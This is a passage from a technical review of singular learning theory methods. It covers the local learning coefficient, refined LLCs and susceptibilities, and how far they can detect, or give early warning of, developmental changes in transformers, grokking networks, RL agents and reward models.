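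Other results make specialization a less convincing explanation for the fall in the LLC. The LLC of the one-head model fell too, although a single head cannot divide the work. In a model with three heads, each head had its own range when the LLC peaked. As the LLC fell, the third head lost its range, and its output became roughly the opposite of the other two heads' combined output. Some changes also did not show up in the LLC. In the model trained on swapped numbers, the two heads' roles became nearly opposite around step 2,400, with no visible effect on the LLC curve. In the ordinary two-head model, the internal matrices continued to become more regular after the LLC had levelled off.

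The LLC also doesn't always fall after a model has learned a task. In a transformer that calculates running totals, the LLC rose until accuracy reached 100% and then stayed level. The model's internal matrices developed directly into their final form, without first forming a messier solution that was later simplified.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

In the sorting models, the LLC fell as the solution became tidier. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the LLC should rise while the model loses a general ability. They used transformers with 2.65 million parameters and the same kind of regression problem as before, with eight numbers in each hidden vector and 16 examples per sequence, but drew the hidden vectors from a fixed list of M vectors, called tasks.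 They trained separate models with M between 1 and 32,768, and one with a new task for every sequence.

A model can solve this problem in two ways. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the hidden vector from the examples and works for any task. The specialized solution is to memorize the M tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The specialized solution is more accurate on the training tasks, especially after only a few examples, but it fails on other tasks.

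To distinguish the general solution from the specialized one, Carroll and colleagues tested the models on new tasks throughout training. Models trained on very few tasks learned the specialized solution directly. Those trained on 362 or more learned the general solution and kept it. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of the general solution, then rose as the model specialized.

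| Number of training tasks | Step with the lowest error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |

The researchers found the same detour without specifying in advance what to look for. They collected every model's predictions at all its checkpoints and calculated the main directions in which they varied. One of the two largest matched the difference between the general and specialized solutions. The researchers caution that such plots can show turning points even for random drift, but they trust this one because it agrees with the error on new tasks.

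The free-energy formula can explain the detour if the general solution has a higher loss and a lower LLC than the specialized one. If this explanation is right, the LLC of the specialized solution should rise with the number of tasks and overtake that of the general solution at about the point where the detour appears. The LLC estimates for fully trained models followed this pattern.

The agreement is incomplete, however. The estimated LLC of the specialized solution unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, and some of the sampler's chains for models with few tasks had not settled. The theory also implies that every model should eventually specialize, since that always lowers the loss on the training tasks, but models trained on at least 362 tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that limited capacity, too little training or a loss of flexibility may explain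 this, but they could not decide between them.

For an indicator, the LLC during training matters more than its final value. In some models trained on fewer tasks, within the range of 16 to 128, the LLC spiked close to the step where the error on new tasks was lowest, which fits a change to a more complex solution. In models trained on more tasks, the spike was smaller or absent, although they lost the general ability too. The LLC of all the models fell at a similar time, which may have hidden the effect of the change. A developer watching the LLC curve could have missed the change in the models with more tasks, whereas a simple test on new tasks detected it.

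### What a falling LLC means

Hoogland and colleagues interpret a falling LLC as a simplification of the model. The experiments support this in a narrow sense. The sampled models' performance stays closer to the checkpoint's, so fewer details of the parameters matter. But this kind of simplification can be good or bad for capability. In LM3 the language model was building its induction circuit, while in LR3 the regression model became less reliable on large inputs. The accuracy of the one-head sorting model didn't change.

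The collapse of weights in the regression model suggests how the LLC can fall. If the layer-normalization weight and bias for one dimension are both zero, the parameters that multiply that dimension in the next matrix have no effect, which lowers the exact LLC. An attention head that always ignores certain positions can similarly leave some parameters with no effect, and the attention patterns of some heads in the regression model stopped depending on the input.

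Hoogland and colleagues point out that this argument requires weights that are exactly zero, and that the collapse may not be complete. They don't know how small the weights would need to be in practice, or whether the collapse accounts for the entire fall. The estimator is barely affected by directions in which the loss curves gently, so the estimated LLC could fall by a large amount while the exact value stays the same.

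The training schedule may also contribute to the falls in the LLC. In the regression model, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, increased until step 250,000 and then decreased. It was rising throughout LR3 and the first part of LR4, when the LLC fell, and falling throughout LR5, when the LLC rose slightly. Lau and colleagues found lower LLCs in image classifiers trained with higher learning rates. The schedule can't explain every fall, since the LLC also fell during LM3, when the language model's learning rate was constant. Repeating the regression experiment with a constant rate would show how much of the decline depends on the schedule.

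### Coincidence and cause

An earlier version of the central paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The 2025 journal version replaced "Drives" with "and". The new title fits the evidence better, because every result about the two models compares curves over time. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work. They call the two models case studies and don't claim that other transformers develop in the same way. Even the clear plateau at step 900 may be partly due to the small vocabulary, since individual bigrams are much rarer with a larger one.

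A change in degeneracy could cause a new structure to form, or the new structure could change the degeneracy. Something else, such as the data or the learning rate, could also cause both. We can detect change without knowing which of these is true, as long as the two reliably occur together. But the cause matters for predicting what the model will do next, or for influencing its development by changing the LLC.

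In the sorting and regression experiments, the researchers went further than watching a single run. They changed the training data, and the LLC changed with it. But swapping numbers in the answers or adding tasks changes both the best solution and its degeneracy, so these experiments cannot separate the two effects. Carroll and colleagues propose intervening more directly by preventing the late collapse of weights and tracking the LLC again. If the missing spikes then appeared in the models with more tasks, the collapse had probably been hiding them. If they did not, the explanation in terms of loss and complexity would be doubtful for those models.

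## Does the signal come before behaviour changes?

So far, every comparison between an LLC curve and a change in a transformer has used a finished training run. In hindsight, it is easy to find a bend in the curve that comes before a new ability. During training, a developer sees the curve only up to the latest checkpoint and has to decide whether a bend means anything. Saying that the LLC changes "before" behaviour can also mean three things, only one of which is an early warning.

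### What "before" can mean

The claim that the signal comes first can mean that the LLC shows a change that is not visible in the average loss. In the regression transformer, for example, the LLC fell by 44 during stage LR4 while the loss hardly moved. This doesn't show that the LLC changed before behaviour did, because a test of the right ability might have shown a change just as early.

A stronger claim is that the LLC changes before any available test of behaviour detects a change. Whether this is true depends on how sensitive the tests are. A developer who replaces an all-or-nothing score with a more sensitive one may find that behaviour changed no later than the LLC did.

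For an early warning, someone must also be able to recognize the change from the checkpoints saved so far, while there is still time to act. The quantity that matters is the lead time:

lead time = t_test − t_signal

The lead time is t_test − t_signal, where t_signal is the training step at which an observer could first have recognized the internal signal and t_test is the step at which a behavioural test first shows the change. The value of t_signal includes any time spent waiting for later checkpoints and for the sampler to finish. If the lead time is negative, the test detected the change first. A positive lead time may still be too short, since pausing a run takes minutes but designing a test for an ability nobody expected could take weeks.

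### The timeline of the induction circuit

The small language model's induction circuit appears at first to offer a long lead time. Hoogland and colleagues found that its heads begin to compose during LM2 (steps 900 to 6,500), meaning that the second-layer heads start reading from the same part of the residual stream that the first-layer heads write to. The induction heads themselves appear only in LM4, which begins at step 8,500, at least 2,000 steps (about 200 million tokens) after composition starts. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit starts to form before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably change.

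However, the evidence for this comes from composition scores, which measure how strongly one head's output feeds into another head, not from the LLC. The LLC also rose during LM2, but the model was learning several other things at the time, so the curve doesn't show how much of the rise came from the beginnings of the circuit. The composition scores would also have been hard to use as a warning, because with eight heads in each layer there are 64 possible pairs, and we can only tell in hindsight which ones end up in the circuit.

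In the LLC itself, the fall during LM3 is a better candidate for an early sign than the rise during LM4. The estimate fell by 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, just before in-context learning emerged. When it rose in LM4, the model was already acquiring that ability.

### Why a plateau takes time to confirm

The boundary between LM3 and LM4 is a low point of the LLC curve at step 8,500. A plateau has to be flatter than the curve on either side of it, and nobody can check this at step 8,500 because the later part of the curve doesn't exist yet.

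Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, and the estimates contain no noise. The developer calculates the slope at a checkpoint from the estimates at the checkpoints just before and after it. The values below are invented.

| Step | LLC relative to step 8,500 | Slope per 1,000 steps | Slope available from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | +0.6 | – | – |
| 8,000 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 8,500 |
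| 8,500 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 9,000 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 9,500 |
| 9,500 | +0.6 | – | – |

At step 9,000, the developer learns that the slope at step 8,500 was zero. That point counts as a plateau only if the curve then steepens again, which the developer learns at step 9,500. The delay from step 8,500 is two checkpoints, or about 100 million tokens. If a test detects in-context learning before step 9,500, the lead time is negative.

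Noise makes the delay longer. Suppose each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of 0.71, and a cautious developer might wait for a change twice that size, 1.41. The LLC rose by about 1 per 1,000 steps in LM4, so the developer would not see a change that large until the checkpoint at step 10,000.

The peak at step 6,500, where the LLC begins to fall, could give the developer more notice. At the average rate in LM3, a fall of 1.41 takes about 1,800 steps, so the developer would recognize it at step 8,500, just as LM4 begins. Running four times as many sampling chains would halve the error and make the fall recognizable at step 7,500, at least 1,000 steps before in-context learning. A useful lead time is therefore possible even in this model, but it depends on the noise, and a small fall in the LLC does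 not indicate what will follow.

The spacing of checkpoints matters just as much. For most of a Pythia run, waiting for two checkpoints takes about 4.2 billion tokens. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the whole rise in in-context learning took only about 2.5 billion.

Other parts of the procedure also need data from later in training. Hoogland and colleagues tuned the sampler on final checkpoints, which a developer doesn't have during training. The developer would have to use checkpoints from an earlier run or a smaller model instead. The smoothing uses points on both sides of each checkpoint, so the newest part of the curve is the least certain, and a later checkpoint can move a plateau or remove it.

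### Grokking

Grokking looks like an ideal test for the LLC, because the training loss gives little sign of the coming change. The standard task is modular addition. On a 53-hour clock, for example, 40 + 20 = 7. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained networks on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums and tested them on the rest (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input.

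The LLC estimate rose to a peak after the networks had memorized the training sums, then fell while accuracy on the held-out sums increased and training accuracy stayed the same. The sampler used only the training sums, so the LLC estimate reflected a change that training accuracy did not show. Cullen and colleagues also report that the peak came before the transition to generalization, which appears to be a positive lead time.

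But this order comes from curves averaged over 100 random seeds, and averaging can create an order that no single run has. Suppose that in every run the LLC rises steadily from zero and drops back to zero at the moment the network groks, and that the runs grok at times spread evenly between 10,000 and 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The average LLC would peak at 10,000 epochs, when the first runs grok, but the average accuracy would not be halfway up until 15,000. The averages would therefore suggest a lead of 5,000 epochs even though no run had any lead. Cullen and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 epochs, so they could measure the lead time in each run, but they report only the averages.

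Even if the LLC peaks before generalization in each run, other measures may too. Cullen and colleagues note that the LLC curve closely follows the loss on the held-out sums, which any developer with held-out data can plot with very little extra work. The trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of curvature, also peaked before generalization. It diverged from the LLC only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. The LLC therefore had no clear advantage over the trace for timing. It would be most useful for abilities that nobody has a held-out test for.

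A fixed LLC threshold would not work as an alarm here. Networks trained with higher learning rates had lower LLC peaks and spent less time between memorizing and generalizing. Wider networks ended with higher LLCs, although all of them learned to generalize.

Cullen and colleagues share the common view that a grokking network moves to a simpler solution, but their exact formulas don't show that the LLC must fall. For the network above, the formula for memorizing gives at most 27,136, while the one for the general solution gives 80,896. These values aren't directly comparable because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as fixed, which leaves out two-thirds of the parameters. The other formula assumes that every hidden unit contributes something distinct, and it gives a value close to the maximum possible LLC, which is half the parameter count. Cullen and colleagues add that the value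 would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer units. A fall in the LLC during grokking is therefore consistent with the theory, but the evidence for it is empirical.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, asked whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to get from memorizing to generalizing, as a formula from chemistry relates energy to the speed of a reaction. He trained 500 small networks on the same task, and 168 of them grokked. He estimated the LLC of each of those 168 once before grokking and once after, so his results can't show when the LLC changed.

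The relationship Lakkapragada found was weak. It also seems to have the wrong sign, since his formula as written predicts a rising line and he counts a falling one as agreement. In chemistry, a reaction's speed depends on the energy barrier between the two states, not on the energy difference between them, and he leaves estimating such barriers to future work. Even a strong relationship would not have given advance warning of grokking, because the calculation requires the network's free energy after it has grokked.

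He then repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition. There, the line sloped upwards or downwards depending on how he detected the transitions in the loss curve, and he calls the result inconclusive. The same problem could affect any study that relates LLC boundaries to later events, because changing how those events are detected can reverse the result.

### A change that a narrow test misses

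In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, the mouse, to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The reward for reaching the cheese is 1, minus about 2% for every extra step. In 40% of training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. The mouse's regret is the gap between its average reward and the highest possible average.

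Most runs passed through the same three policies. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and picked up the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 random seeds, the LLC estimate averaged 28 during the first policy, 126 during the second and 329 during the third. It rose quickly at each change of policy, as the regret dropped.

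Elliott and colleagues predicted this pattern by extending the free-energy formula from loss to regret. Their proof covers the best possible policies. For policies that are only locally optimal, like the first two, it requires an extra condition that has to be checked in each case.

Elliott and colleagues identified the three policies from the agent's behaviour, so the rises in the LLC show that it changes along with behaviour, not that it changes first. They also tested whether the LLC was just the regret on a different scale. The LLC rose by different amounts per unit change in regret at the two changes of policy, which rules out a straight-line relationship but not a curved one. The LLC also declined gradually late in every run, when the policy and the regret hardly changed, which is better evidence that it adds information.

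The experiment also included a case in which a behavioural test is too narrow. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner does as well as one that heads for the cheese. Both have zero regret, so testing only these levels would not reveal the change from the second policy to the third. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC on these levels alone to see whether it would still reflect the change.

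The January 2026 abstract states without qualification that the signal comes before behaviour changes. A later version says only that the change is "frequently" visible, either as a spike in the estimate or as a sudden change in its slope. It also reports that the estimates varied much more, within and between runs, than those made on all levels. It doesn't give the number of runs in which the change was visible.

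The LLC can differ here because the sampler measures the regret of slightly altered agents. Two agents can both play the corner levels perfectly, but small parameter changes may do more harm to the one that has to locate the cheese. This supports the claim that the LLC can reveal a change that a particular test misses. It does not establish that the LLC changes before behaviour does, because the mouse's behaviour on the other levels was changing at the same time, as its regret on all levels showed.

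Elliott and colleagues predicted one change of policy without any internal signal. They fitted a formula to runs with different reward discounts and shares of corner levels, and it gave the number of training steps between the first policy and the second with an error of at most 9.1%. For the settings above, it predicts about 990 steps. This worked because they had already trained the same agent many times. The order of the policies was less reliable. Agents with some settings always skipped the second policy, and with one setting, whether they skipped it depended on the seed.

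### Measures built for one mechanism

If researchers already know how a network performs a task, they can use progress measures to track how that mechanism forms. Hoogland and colleagues compare the LLC with such measures, which Boaz Barak and others derived in 2022 and Neel Nanda and others in 2023. Nanda's group first worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, then used progress measures to track how the mechanism forms. Cullen and colleagues describe this mechanism as a circuit of Fourier features, which represent numbers by sine and cosine waves.

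According to Hoogland and colleagues, both kinds of measure can reveal developments that don't show in the loss, but the LLC doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism in advance. This matters most for an ability that no earlier model had, because there is no finished network with that ability to reverse-engineer. But someone still has to find out what the change in the LLC means.

Composition scores detected the beginnings of the induction circuit in LM2, when the LLC curve showed no sign of it. Researchers knew to measure these scores because Elhage and colleagues had already described how such heads work together. A developer could therefore use progress measures for abilities that earlier models had and the LLC for changes that nobody expected. This approach makes sense only if the LLC doesn't produce too many false alarms.

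### False alarms and misses

None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate (the share of LLC signals not followed by a change in behaviour) or a miss rate (the share of changes in behaviour not preceded by a signal). Both rates depend on a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a signal and how soon the change must follow.

There are examples of both false alarms and misses. No known change in the model explains the extra boundaries late in three of the language-model runs. In all 25 mouse runs, the LLC turned downwards after the mouse had learned the best policy, so a developer who took this as a sign of a new ability would have been wrong every time. The misses include some of Carroll and colleagues' regression transformers, which lost their general solution without a visible spike in the LLC.

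Measuring false alarms requires runs in which behaviour never changes. Lakkapragada had 332 networks that never grokked but estimated the LLC only for those that did. If the LLC also rose and fell in many of the networks that didn't grok, its peak would be a poor sign of grokking.

Estimating how often an indicator misses a change takes many runs. Even if it caught the change in all 25 runs of an experiment, its true miss rate could be up to 11%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound would apply only to new runs of the same experiment, but a developer would need the miss rate for a much larger model and an ability that nobody has seen before.

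## Finding which part of the model changed, and on which data

An LLC estimate is one number for all of a model's parameters and all the text it trains on. When the small language model's LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the curve didn't show which of the model's 16 attention heads had changed, or on what kind of text. Hoogland and colleagues had to find that out with separate scores for structures they already knew about. Researchers have since used the same sampling procedure (SGLD) to get more detail, either by estimating the LLC for one part of the model or one kind of data, or by measuring how the losses of the sampled models vary together.

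### Refined LLCs

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) narrows the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC measures one component, such as an attention head, with every other parameter frozen at its value in the checkpoint, so the volume law applies to the component's parameters alone. The data-refined LLC leaves all parameters free but uses the loss on different data, such as computer code. The two can be combined, and "refined LLC" (rLLC) refers to either one or to the combination. In practice, the sampler changes only the chosen parameters and takes its batches from the chosen data.

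If V(t) is the volume of the component's settings with excess loss below t, the refined LLC is the limit of

−log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

as t goes to zero. This is the same exponent as before. For the loss v², halving t multiplies the length of the interval by 0.71, which gives 1/2. Wang and colleagues interpret the number as the bits of extra precision it takes to halve the excess loss.

The refined LLCs of the parts don't add up to the LLC of the whole. For the loss (u+v)², λ is 1/2 for both parameters together and also 1/2 for each one with the other frozen. For u²v² at the origin, λ is 1/2 for both together but 0 for each alone, because neither parameter affects the loss while the other is zero. If u then moves to 1, the loss in v becomes v² and the weight-refined LLC of v rises to 1/2, although v hasn't moved. A change in one head's refined LLC curve can therefore be due to a change in another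 head.

Estimating the LLC on data that differs from the training data makes the problem with local minima worse. Training on mixed text lowers the average loss across all of it, so a small change to the model's parameters could usually lower its loss on code alone, even at the end of training. Although the true LLCs are unknown, Wang and colleagues expect heads with higher estimates to have higher true LLCs.

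### Sixteen heads during training

Wang and colleagues applied refined LLCs to the language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found the five stages. They first classified the heads by what each head does at the end of training, so that they could compare the curves with this classification. For most heads, they replaced the head's output with its average over the dataset, collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked these tokens against a list of patterns.

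| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2, first layer | Attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 1, first layer | Attends almost only to the current token |
| Induction | 2, second layer | Continue repeated sequences |
| Multigram | 5 in the first layer, 6 in the second | Help to complete common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from" |

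The heads' weight-refined LLC curves looked alike early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues clustered the heads with four algorithms, using only these curves, and the groups largely matched the types of head. In the second layer, all four separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. In the first layer, a division into two groups put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. That head had attended mostly to spaces early in training, so its curve may have reflected a real difference from the other multigram heads.

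Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye, and eight curves per layer are too few for the standard measures of cluster quality. Testing the grouping on new runs is a better check. They trained the model three more times with different seeds and, using the groups from the original run, sorted most of the new heads correctly.

Hoogland and colleagues found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs, but in some of these extra runs the whole model's LLC never fell, so there was no LM3. The LLCs of the multigram heads, however, began to fall after LM2 in every run. The curves of individual heads may therefore be a more reliable sign of this change than the whole model's curve, which defines the stages.

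In the second layer, multigram heads with a higher final LLC had memorized more sequences. The induction and bracket-matching heads had low LLCs, so the heads most responsible for in-context learning were among the least complex. These results fit the interpretation of the LLC as the length of a message, since a rule for continuing repeated text is shorter than a long list of phrases.

Simpler methods give some of the same information. One replaces a head's output with its output on a different text and records how much the loss rises. At the end of training, this method ranked the heads in nearly the same order as their LLCs, with less computation. It also distinguished several types of head during training, although one induction head stood out less than in the LLC curves. The trace of the Hessian distinguished some types too, but its curves were noisier.

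### Comparing ordinary text with code

Wang and colleagues predicted that the multigram heads would have lower LLCs on code than on ordinary text, because code contains fewer of the phrases those heads have memorized. They also predicted that the induction heads would have higher LLCs on code, because code repeats variable names and syntax. The estimates agreed with both predictions.

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same LLC on ordinary text at the end of training, but 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues then looked at the tokens that each head helps with most. In their examples, the tokens for 1:6 involve more punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with that head having partly specialized in code.

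The code curves also showed that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6. Wang and colleagues confirmed this order by removing each head and measuring when the other began to provide in-context learning. The formation of both heads had looked like a single stage, LM4, on the whole-model curve.

Most other changes of data barely changed the shape of the whole-model curve. On children's stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages, the curve was mainly higher or lower than the original. But in some of these curves, the fall that defines LM3 came between steps 5,500 and 8,000 instead of 6,500 and 8,500. Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to a slightly higher nβ in the sampler, not to the data. If they are right, a small change in one setting can move a boundary by 1,000 steps, which is as long as the lead time calculated in the previous section.

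### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find a structure that nobody had described in this model. A single head can learn a simple multigram, but a more complex one may need heads in both layers to work together. The researchers suspected that heads would start working together in this way around LM3, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model, and that this would displace some of the simple multigrams.

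Testing this required measuring how much each head stores about simple multigrams, so they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions, instead of real text, as the target for a data-refined LLC. For each head, this LLC was similar to the ordinary one early in training, but began to fall relative to it around LM3.

The large fall in the previous-token and induction heads was easy to explain because these heads were losing their early role in predicting multigrams. The equally large fall in the first layer's multigram heads was surprising because they seemed to predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were forgetting simple sequences and starting to pass information to the second layer's multigram heads, an arrangement they call the multigram circuit.

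To check the idea further, they compared what heads do at step 8,500 with what they do at the end of training. One first-layer head helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient" at first, but later helped to close brackets. Another stopped predicting "ago" in phrases like "years ago", and a second-layer head took over that task. They also found that composition scores between the multigram heads of the two layers rose during LM4.

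The most direct check was to interrupt the connection between the first layer's multigram heads and head 1:5 in the second layer, which specializes in matching brackets. Wang and colleagues replaced the first-layer heads' output with its average, but only where 1:5 receives it, and tested the model on artificial sentences. This increased the loss on nested brackets from about the time when the heads' LLCs had suggested a change of role, but by the end of training it had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. This is good evidence that 1:5 relies on the first layer for nested brackets. The evidence for a circuit is only indirect for the other five multigram heads in the second layer.

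### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC needs a separate sampling run for each component and each kind of data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how a component would respond to a small change in the data. The paper calls this response a susceptibility, a term from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly its magnetization responds to a weak magnetic field.

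Suppose a small fraction h of the training data is replaced by code. Let φ be the excess loss on the original data when only one head's parameters vary, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the sampled models. The head's susceptibility to code is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

with the derivative taken at h = 0. Here, ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data, and Cov is the covariance over the sampled models, which is positive if φ and ΔL tend to rise together. Adding code to the data makes models with a high loss on code less probable. If these are also the models with a high φ, the average of φ falls.

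The table gives invented values for four sampled models and two heads. Both heads have the same four values of φ to keep the example simple.

| Sampled model | φ | ΔL when head A varies | ΔL when head B varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For head A, the average of φ times ΔL is 0.100 and the product of the two averages is 0.075. The covariance is the difference, 0.025, so χ = −0.025. With nβ = 30, replacing 1% of the data with code would lower the average of φ by about 0.0075, from 0.25 to 0.2425. For head B, ΔL is the same in every sample, so χ is zero and the head doesn't respond to code.

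The covariance uses only samples drawn for the original data, so testing another change of data doesn't require retraining the model or rerunning the sampler. The change can be as small as giving more weight to one token in one context. Baker and colleagues calculate these per-token susceptibilities and subtract each head's average. A negative result means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive result suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

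Baker and colleagues tested the method on a 3-million-parameter transformer of the same design, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They found that the main patterns in how the heads' susceptibilities vary from token to token separate the induction heads from the multigram heads. The susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the loss on each token and with the change in loss from removing a head, so they provide information that these simpler measures don't.

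But the structure is a small part of the total variation. A single pattern accounts for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, where the next largest accounts for 0.4%. Later work on a larger model suggests that the largest pattern mostly reflects what all tokens have in common. If so, the differences between heads depend on a small remainder that sampling noise could easily affect.

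### Hundreds of clusters in a larger model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens, each with its surrounding context, from 13 kinds of text, including code, scientific articles and legal documents. For each token, they listed the susceptibility of every attention head, and removed the pattern common to all tokens, which would otherwise dominate the comparison.

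They then linked each token to those with the most similar lists and used an algorithm that found 510 clusters, which are groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. One cluster contains the exponent 2 in algebra, another the words "True" and "False", and another the commas in lists of email addresses. The same token can belong to different clusters depending on its role. For example, a full stop is in one cluster when it is a decimal point and in another when it ends a statement.

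Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory of patterns in the data. Two tokens should have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. They can also have similar susceptibilities if the reasons differ but the model hasn't learned the difference. On this account, a cluster that splits in two during training could mark a distinction the model has just learned. The theory can't be tested directly on real text, because that would require knowing the true probability of every possible next token.

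Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Half of the clusters matched a feature. The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so we wouldn't expect every cluster to match, but it's unclear how many of the unmatched clusters are meaningful. Tokens that clustered together in the 14-million-parameter model also stayed close together in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that the clusters are an accident of one small model.

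*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities through the training of a very small language model. It plots them at successive checkpoints using UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two or three dimensions. Distinct regions appeared in the plots as training went on. One corresponds to the induction circuit, and another, which the paper names the "spacing fin", to a previously unknown structure for counting spaces and similar tokens. Development was very similar across random seeds. Gordon and colleagues add that the responses to patterns such as repeated text and brackets were small at first and then grew quickly.

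A growing response to one kind of text would be a more specific signal than a bend in the LLC curve. To calculate a lead time, researchers would need to compare the response's growth with behavioural tests at the same checkpoints. The UMAP plots are weaker evidence because UMAP can distort distances. Gordon and colleagues use the plots only for illustration.

### Using susceptibilities to change a model

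If susceptibilities measure how a model depends on its data, they should also show how to change the data to get a different model. Using them this way is called patterning, and its first demonstration used a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tests it on reward models with billions of parameters.

A reward model scores answers, and developers train chatbots to produce answers with high scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Since the better answer is often longer, reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, even when they are wrong. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this bias by pairing good and bad answers written in various styles. The good answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, and the bad answer does in the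 Hard part. The styles match in the Normal part.

The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on about 75,000 pairs of answers. They sampled models near the result and calculated how the loss on each part of RM-Bench would respond to giving more weight to each training pair. This gave a table χ with three rows and 74,508 columns. They chose a target dμ = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard, and gave pair j the weight

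ρ_j = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)_j.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table. It finds the smallest change in the weights that would produce the target if the response were linear, and α = 250 sets the strength. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. They also tried a finer target that treats five subject areas separately.

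| Accuracy (%), average of five runs | Original | Three-part target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The new model depended less on style but was no more accurate overall. The gain on Hard was 36 points for chat questions and almost nothing for code. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs and needs no retraining, has gained up to 13.2 points on a different reward model.

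Since length is the obvious bias, Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested whether weights based on length alone would work as well. In a single run, these weights raised accuracy on Hard to 72.0%, but lowered it on Easy to 46.3% and lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 9.4 points. In the same comparison, the weights from susceptibilities lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 1.5 points. The researchers didn't tune the length-only method, so a weaker version might do better. They also didn't compare their weights with ones calculated from gradients, an older way of estimating each training example's influence.

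A second control tested whether the weights explained a failure. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on these questions fell by 44 points in the Easy part. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer is preferred to a short refusal, because the method had greatly reduced the weight of these pairs and reversed more than a quarter of them. When they reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank to 13 points and the gain on Hard stayed the same. Susceptibilities had therefore helped identify training data that strongly affected a particular behaviour.

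RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the gains on Hard show that the method can move a model towards a chosen score, but not that it makes the model better at judging answers. Accuracy fell with both targets on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent test, although the researchers also consulted it when choosing their settings. The researchers point out that the weight changes were also too large for the linear theory to be reliable. The theory therefore explains the direction of the change better than its size.

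The same weights worked on other models without new sampling. They raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Reusing the weights saves computation, since computing the original susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The results also suggest that the weights partly describe the data rather than the internals of one model.

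The study supports the claim that susceptibilities can find influential data in a large model. It doesn't test whether susceptibilities can find the responsible component, because the researchers measured the loss of the entire model rather than of individual heads. They also studied only one checkpoint, so the results provide no evidence about developmental stages.

### Naming what the methods find

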